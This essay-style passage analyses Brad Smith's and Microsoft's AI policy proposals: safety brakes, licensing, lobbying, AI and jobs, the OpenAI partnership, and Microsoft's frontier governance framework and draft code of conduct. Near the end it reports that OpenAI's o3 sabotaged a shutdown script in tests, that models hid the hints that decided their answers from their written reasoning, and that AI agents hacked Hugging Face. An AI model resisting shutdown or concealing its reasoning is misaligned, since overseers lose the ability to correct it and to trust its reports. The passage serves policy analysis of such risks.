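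Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. He said the company was putting security ahead of other work and would tie part of senior executives' pay to it. His testimony was consistent with the book's claim about responsibility, but it came after outsiders had documented the failure. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese government, attacked organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. The United States had no working review board by then, because the Trump administration had dismissed its members that January.

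### Licences and safety brakes

Smith's call for AI law became much more specific in May 2023, when Microsoft published *Governing AI*. Its five-point blueprint began with building on government safety frameworks and requiring safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Microsoft also wanted a new US agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Cloud providers would have to know who was using those models, much as banks have to know their customers. Fortune (2023) reported that Google instead wanted existing regulators to update their rules for AI.

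A safety brake lets humans slow or stop an AI system. Microsoft compared it to the brakes in lifts and high-speed trains. Under the blueprint, a government would first decide which systems were risky enough to need one, such as those that run an electricity grid or a water supply. Developers would build in the brake, and operators would test it regularly. Those systems would run only in licensed data centres, which would provide a second way to stop them. In written testimony that GeekWire quoted in September 2023, Smith said every brake should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system.

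Detection is the difficult part, and a brake is useless if nobody notices the problem in time. Operators would also need another way to run the grid after switching off the AI. And a brake in one data centre can't stop an AI agent that has already broken into someone else's computers. Smith seemed confident that engineers could solve such problems. In June 2023 he told Euronews that safety brakes at multiple layers would keep AI under human control, and that AI was not a threat to humanity (Pitchers, 2023).

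Smith's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, he named three priorities for the government: faster innovation, wider use of AI and exports to allies. He asked for quicker federal permits for energy projects and data centres, and for more public money for research. Smith and the other three executives at the hearing urged a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong wrote in *Transcript* (2025). But when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help develop standards, Smith said yes, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said he didn't think so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

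Those three priorities are consistent with the 2023 blueprint, but they did not include a new licensing agency. Smith had good reason to talk about something else, since the Trump administration and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy AI regulation, and Microsoft needed government help to build data centres. Still, a company that thinks the greatest danger is governments moving too slowly should say so even when governments don't want to hear it.

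### Smith's 2026 proposals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions soon eased. Smith complained to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government had been right to act on the information it had about Fable, and that someone needed to assess frontier models before release. But he objected that officials had only one tool, which legal experts said Congress had not designed for models used over the internet. He also worried that foreign customers might not buy American AI if Washington could cut off the supply.

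Smith went further in a BBC interview that October, summarised in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted safety brakes on AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the companies running the models and in the cloud services hosting them. He also wanted a law requiring incident reports, so that victims would learn when an AI agent had broken into their systems. Most important, in his view, government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, as inspectors do with aircraft. He considered voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. The same week, Nadella called for an emergency brake that would let an authorised person stop a model mid-task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

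Incident reports are perhaps the most practical of the three. Companies already have to disclose many data breaches, and a regulator could learn from reports without first settling how safe a model has to be. Approval before release is more demanding, because evaluators need a standard for refusing a model and the legal power to refuse it. Smith wanted Britain to lead because he thought its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. But Sunil (2026) noted in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* that the institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements. Microsoft has made such an agreement, which covers tests of its models by the institute and its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

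On 9 November 2026 Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2018 call on cyberspace. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. This is another voluntary coalition that lacks some of the most important members.

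The declaration adopts one of Smith's October proposals almost in full. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which is broader than a brake for critical infrastructure. The signatories also commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, and nothing obliges them to tell victims. They promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but no authority has to approve a model before release. Developers will support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines, no penalties and no shared risk limit beyond which a company must stop.

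### Whose interests the rules would serve

Critics often suspect that large technology companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. Smith has conceded part of the point. Windows Central reported that he acknowledged to an interviewer that Microsoft could handle the administrative work of complying with rules, and that he warned against onerous requirements that would raise costs. Badly made rules could hurt start-ups without Microsoft's resources. Smith also wanted industry to play a large part in writing the rules, according to the September 2023 article *It’s time to regulate AI like cars and drugs*. Licences for data centres would suit a company that already owns hundreds of them, and brakes in the cloud would give the big cloud providers a permanent role in controlling other firms' AI.

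Microsoft's lobbying on particular laws gives the suspicion more weight:

- **The EU's AI Act.** *Time* reported in 2023 that Microsoft and Google had lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, and not on those that build general-purpose models.
- **California's AB 3211.** This 2024 bill would have required labels on AI-generated content. A trade group that represents Microsoft called it unworkable, and Microsoft supported it after amendments. It never reached a final vote.
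- **The proposed ban on state AI laws.** The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, publicly warned against such a ban. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

The last case is the hardest to reconcile with the book. A single national law would be simpler for companies than fifty state laws, but Congress had no such law ready, so the ban would have left many AI systems with less regulation for years. Smith had praised Washington state in 2020 for passing a facial recognition law without waiting for Congress.

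However, several of his proposals would burden Microsoft. A licensing agency could turn down its data centres, and incident reports would expose failures in its cloud. Approval before release would burden it more now that it builds its own frontier models than in 2023, when it relied on OpenAI for them. Microsoft also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which Meta refused to sign. The blueprint's model licences would apply only to the most capable systems, which very few start-ups can afford to train.

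Self-interest doesn't make the proposals wrong. Aircraft makers benefit from safety certification too, because people won't fly in planes they don't trust. Whom a rule protects depends on who sets the tests, whether small firms get help with the cost, and whether a regulator can say no to Microsoft. Smith has been much clearer about the need for rules than about these details, which are usually what lobbyists try to influence.

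## Jobs, data and Microsoft's move to frontier AI

The book's chapter on jobs deals with AI that works well and still puts people out of work, whereas Smith's proposals for law mostly concern AI that goes wrong. The chapter grew out of Microsoft's December 2017 essay *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*, which opens in Brooklyn on 20 December 1922. The horses of Fire Engine 205 charge out of their station as usual, but they are heading to a ceremony at Borough Hall instead of a fire. At the ceremony, a motorised engine will replace them.

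### Horses, hay and banks

Smith described the shift from horses to cars in a 2018 talk at Princeton, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a live blog from CITP, the university's technology policy centre. In 1888 Bertha Benz took her husband's car and drove their children 70 kilometres to her mother's house, making repairs on the way. A photograph of New York in 1905 still shows streets full of horses and hardly any cars, but twenty years later the horses had gone. Brooklyn's fire horses stayed in service for 34 years after Benz's trip. Smith told his audience to think about AI over ten to thirty years rather than the next one or two.

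Smith thought the indirect effects of cars replacing horses mattered more than the jobs lost in stables. People needed a way to pay for cars, so consumer credit grew. Advertisers invented logos that drivers could recognise at a glance as they sped past billboards. Farmers had fewer horses to feed, so they switched from hay to wheat and corn. Prices collapsed and farmers fell behind on their loans, causing rural banks to fail. Smith traces federal deposit insurance and farm subsidies to that crisis. According to Kovatch's summary of the essay in *The Horse's Job In a High-Tech World*, some government bureaus even blamed the loss of horses for the Depression itself.

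That chain is plausible but a bit too simple. American farm prices had already crashed in 1920 and 1921, when wartime demand ended and European farms recovered. Still, nobody in 1905 would have looked at a car and predicted a bank failure in Kansas, and the example is a good reason to be humble about predicting what AI will do to an economy.

Smith was less humble about new occupations, telling the Princeton audience that most of the jobs awaiting children then in kindergarten did not exist yet. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. That change took almost eighty years, but Smith's kindergartners would start work about fifteen years after his talk. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on the forecast. He said people would need new skills and career paths, and that society might need a new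 social contract, with different labour protections and a different safety net.

### If people are the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief also used horses, but to make a much darker point. Smith's story is about people who lost work that depended on horses and found other work, while Leontief compared workers to the horses themselves. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that horses were still indispensable in 1910 despite decades of radical technological progress, but by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85%. By then, engines could do nearly everything a horse did for less than the cost of keeping one, and no new occupation employed horses in anything like the old numbers.

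For a while Leontief seemed to be right about people too. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, and each business cycle had left it higher than the one before, but then the trend stopped. The end of the trend counts against him, but less than it might seem, because an optimist in 1900 could have pointed to an equally long run of failed warnings about horses.

The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can do everything a worker does. If AI is a perfect substitute, employers will use only AI whenever it is cheaper, and Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, grants that this hardly needs an argument. He objects that the conclusion depends entirely on assuming perfect substitution. Real jobs vary greatly in how much of them a machine can take over, and a technology can replace people in some tasks while making them more useful in others.

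Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee give a different reply in a passage that DeLong quotes in *Must-Read* (2015). They argue that people, unlike horses, can own capital, so people could live on the income from machines. People can also vote for policies that protect them. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that ownership has always been very uneven and is becoming more so. They therefore concede a good deal to Leontief about wages and rely on politics to fix the result.

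Smith answered that nurses, teachers, therapists and social workers would use AI without losing their jobs to it, because their work needs empathy. Kovatch's article unintentionally shows the weakness in this answer. She argues that horses are not obsolete by listing the work they still do, such as helping veterans with trauma and taking part in prison programmes. Very few horses do this work, even though it is valuable and depends on emotional contact.

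### The first job to go

In June 2018 Smith predicted that the first job AI would eliminate was taking orders at a fast-food drive-through. He reasoned that the job consists of listening to someone speak and entering the order in a computer. He guessed that customers would be talking to computers within three to five years, according to CRN's *Microsoft President Smith On The GitHub Acquisition, Regulating AI*.

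People were still taking most orders when the deadline passed in June 2023. McDonald's tried an automated system from IBM in more than 100 restaurants and ended the trial in 2024. Taco Bell had voice AI in over 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, but the company was reconsidering where to use it after customers confused it or placed prank orders, including one for 18,000 cups of water. Companies did try to automate the job Smith picked, but he was wrong about the date, and the job still exists.

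He also miscounted the tasks. The person who takes the order often takes the money, packs the bag and sorts out mistakes as well. Smith suggested a better method than his 2018 one in an essay of June 2026. He advised workers to break a job into its tasks and sort them into those they can hand over to AI, those they can do with its help and those that still need a human, as GeekWire reported.

### What has happened to employment

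Some of the strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies doesn't easily explain the decline, though higher interest rates and earlier overhiring could still have hurt junior staff more than senior staff.

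Broader studies found little effect of AI on jobs or pay. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that it had found no discernible disruption in the American labour market since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among workers highly exposed to AI, but they saw signs of slower hiring of young workers.

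These findings are compatible. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring juniors adds nobody to the layoff figures. The Danish data also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Smith's history would lead us to expect small early effects, but Leontief would also have seen small effects in the horse market of 1905.

Company layoffs are much weaker evidence. Microsoft cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and about 9,000 more that July. In April Nadella had said that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, and many press reports linked this to the layoffs. Microsoft cited organisational changes and fewer layers of management, and did not say that AI had taken over the work. It had about 228,000 employees in June 2025, the same as a year earlier, so hiring had roughly offset departures up to then.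 Its rapidly growing spending on data centres also gave it a reason to save on salaries, whether or not AI could do anyone's job.

In March 2025 New York added a box to its mandatory layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked it, according to an analysis quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Some may have left it blank even where AI played a part, since an employer gains nothing by ticking it. The same analysis found that one of the main bottlenecks in software work was deciding and specifying what to build, which AI doesn't remove by writing code faster.

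Microsoft has followed much of the book's advice on training. In 2020 it started a programme with LinkedIn, which it owns, to teach digital skills to 25 million people during the pandemic. In July 2025, a week after announcing the 9,000 job cuts, it launched Microsoft Elevate, which promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years and aimed to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. It also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and a teachers' union in funding an academy to train teachers. The targets measure how many people are trained or gain credentials, but not whether they find jobs or earn more. Giving schools free technology also creates future customers.

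Smith's outlook in June 2026 was close to the book's. He argued that AI would take decades to spread because people and institutions change more slowly than models improve. But he treated the booing of AI at that spring's graduation ceremonies as a "powerful wake-up call for the tech sector", according to Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), and noted that young people had led the adoption of new digital technology for half a century. He was right to take the complaint seriously, but his timetable is open to question because a company can buy an AI agent over the internet without waiting for anyone to build roads or petrol stations.

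### Data and who leads in AI

The book also challenges Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that AI will tend towards monopoly. Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that a company with more data builds a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data, until nobody can catch up. He expected a few American and Chinese firms to take most of the gains.

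Smith and Browne reply that data is not scarce in the way oil is. Many organisations can use the same data without using it up, people keep producing more of it, and no single company holds most of it. Smaller organisations could therefore compete by pooling their data. One of their examples is the Fred Hutchinson cancer centre in Seattle, where researchers wanted to combine patient data held by different institutions. Pooling data requires licences that make sharing legally simple and techniques that let others learn from data without exposing anyone's records. Smith and Browne want companies and governments to develop both. In 2020 Microsoft launched an Open Data Campaign, aiming to start 20 collaborations by 2022.

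The argument is good for medical research, where useful records sit in separate institutions. But it missed the main source of data for the language models that followed, which developers trained largely on text from the public web, often without asking the people who wrote it. OpenAI had no search engine or social network and still got ahead of Google with ChatGPT, which counts against Lee's version of the monopoly argument. Lee's conclusion held up better than his reasoning, because training a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, takes so much computing that few organisations can pay for it. Shared data does little to change that.

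### From OpenAI's backer to its competitor

On 22 July 2019, seven weeks before the book came out, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Its commitments later reached about $13 billion. The partnership gave OpenAI the computing power it needed and allowed Microsoft to build OpenAI's models into its own products. It did far more for Microsoft's position in AI than open data did.

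The terms changed in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft then held a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing. In April 2026 the companies loosened the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

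The October deal also freed Microsoft to pursue very advanced AI on its own, which its earlier contract had restricted. Nine days later it announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its Microsoft AI division (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and "humanist" as always working in the service of people. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft now had a "best-of-both environment", with freedom to build models and continued access to OpenAI's, though he expected that getting fully on that path would take several years. He said in an interview cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* that Microsoft "needs to be self-sufficient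 in AI".

Self-sufficiency is expensive. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on capital investment in the last three months of 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. By September 2026 it had its own models for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription, which it lists beside Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. It advertises the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, as "competitive" at a "mid-weight price", so it is apparently not claiming the lead. Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models and has also invested in Anthropic, so it has a stake in several of the leaders and a good chance of profiting whoever wins. This position is much closer to Lee's picture of the industry than to the book's.

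### Rules for Microsoft's own models

A company that builds frontier models has to decide when one is too dangerous to release. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers promised governments that they would set out how they make that decision, and Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025. It covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added large-scale manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

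Testing starts with general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft runs them during training and again before release, then at least every six months. A model with frontier abilities goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers use fine-tuning, extra tools and teams of agents to get the most dangerous performance they can out of it. They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a medium rating means the model can do software tasks that take a person a few hours. High means it can do several days of general work or the vast majority of coding at expert level, and critical means it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of what human researchers cost.

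Microsoft may release a model with a high or critical rating only after safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or low. If it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it promises to pause development as well as release. This is a serious commitment, but Microsoft's executives make the final decision. Assessors may consider how much a model adds to the danger from tools already available, so the acceptable level of risk can rise as competitors release more capable systems. The promise to pause would matter most for loss of control, but it has no clear trigger there because Microsoft has not yet defined ratings for that risk. It is still researching how to test for it and how much of it to accept.

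The draft code of conduct of 14 September 2026 concerns how the models themselves should behave. In it Microsoft predicts superintelligent systems within a decade and calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reported. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Its main requirements, as described by Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, are these:

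- A model must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- It must keep its reasoning visible and must not conceal what it does.
- It must stay within the task it has been given and not expand its own goals.
- Any other AI agents it delegates work to must follow rules at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down.
- It must never help with a cyberattack or weapons of mass destruction, whatever a user or business customer asks.

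The shutdown rule addresses behaviour that researchers have already seen. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script in tests, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. A written rule therefore isn't enough, because the model has to follow it under pressure to finish a task. Visible reasoning can be unreliable too. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models often left out of their written reasoning the hints that had determined their answers, so a model could show its reasoning at every step and still mislead the reader.

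Microsoft had not begun training models on the code when it published the draft. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company opened a six-week consultation and planned a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide models from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models. The company cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency, but the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so the code wouldn't have applied to them.

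Smith and Browne anticipated the general concern in their principles of accountability and transparency. But in 2019 the typical worry was a system whose owner couldn't or wouldn't explain a decision about a loan or a prison sentence. The book's principles don't deal specifically with a model that hides its reasoning from its own developer or tries to avoid being switched off. The book also didn't prepare readers for Microsoft to set up a team to build superintelligence.

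The draft appeared during an argument about slowing AI down, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to do so. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Nadella said Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Smith had responded less warmly in June, when Axios listed "hypocritical warnings" among his complaints about the industry and cited an Anthropic essay on the benefits of slowing down.

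Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". But when Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, asked him about a safety pact between the laboratories, he declined to say whether Microsoft would take part. He called for companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, and pointed out that nobody had settled who those parties should be or how evaluators would work inside a company. Disclosure would help outsiders judge when to slow down, but would not itself slow development. Microsoft also has less to lose from a general slowdown than the companies ahead of it, which would have to wait while it caught up.
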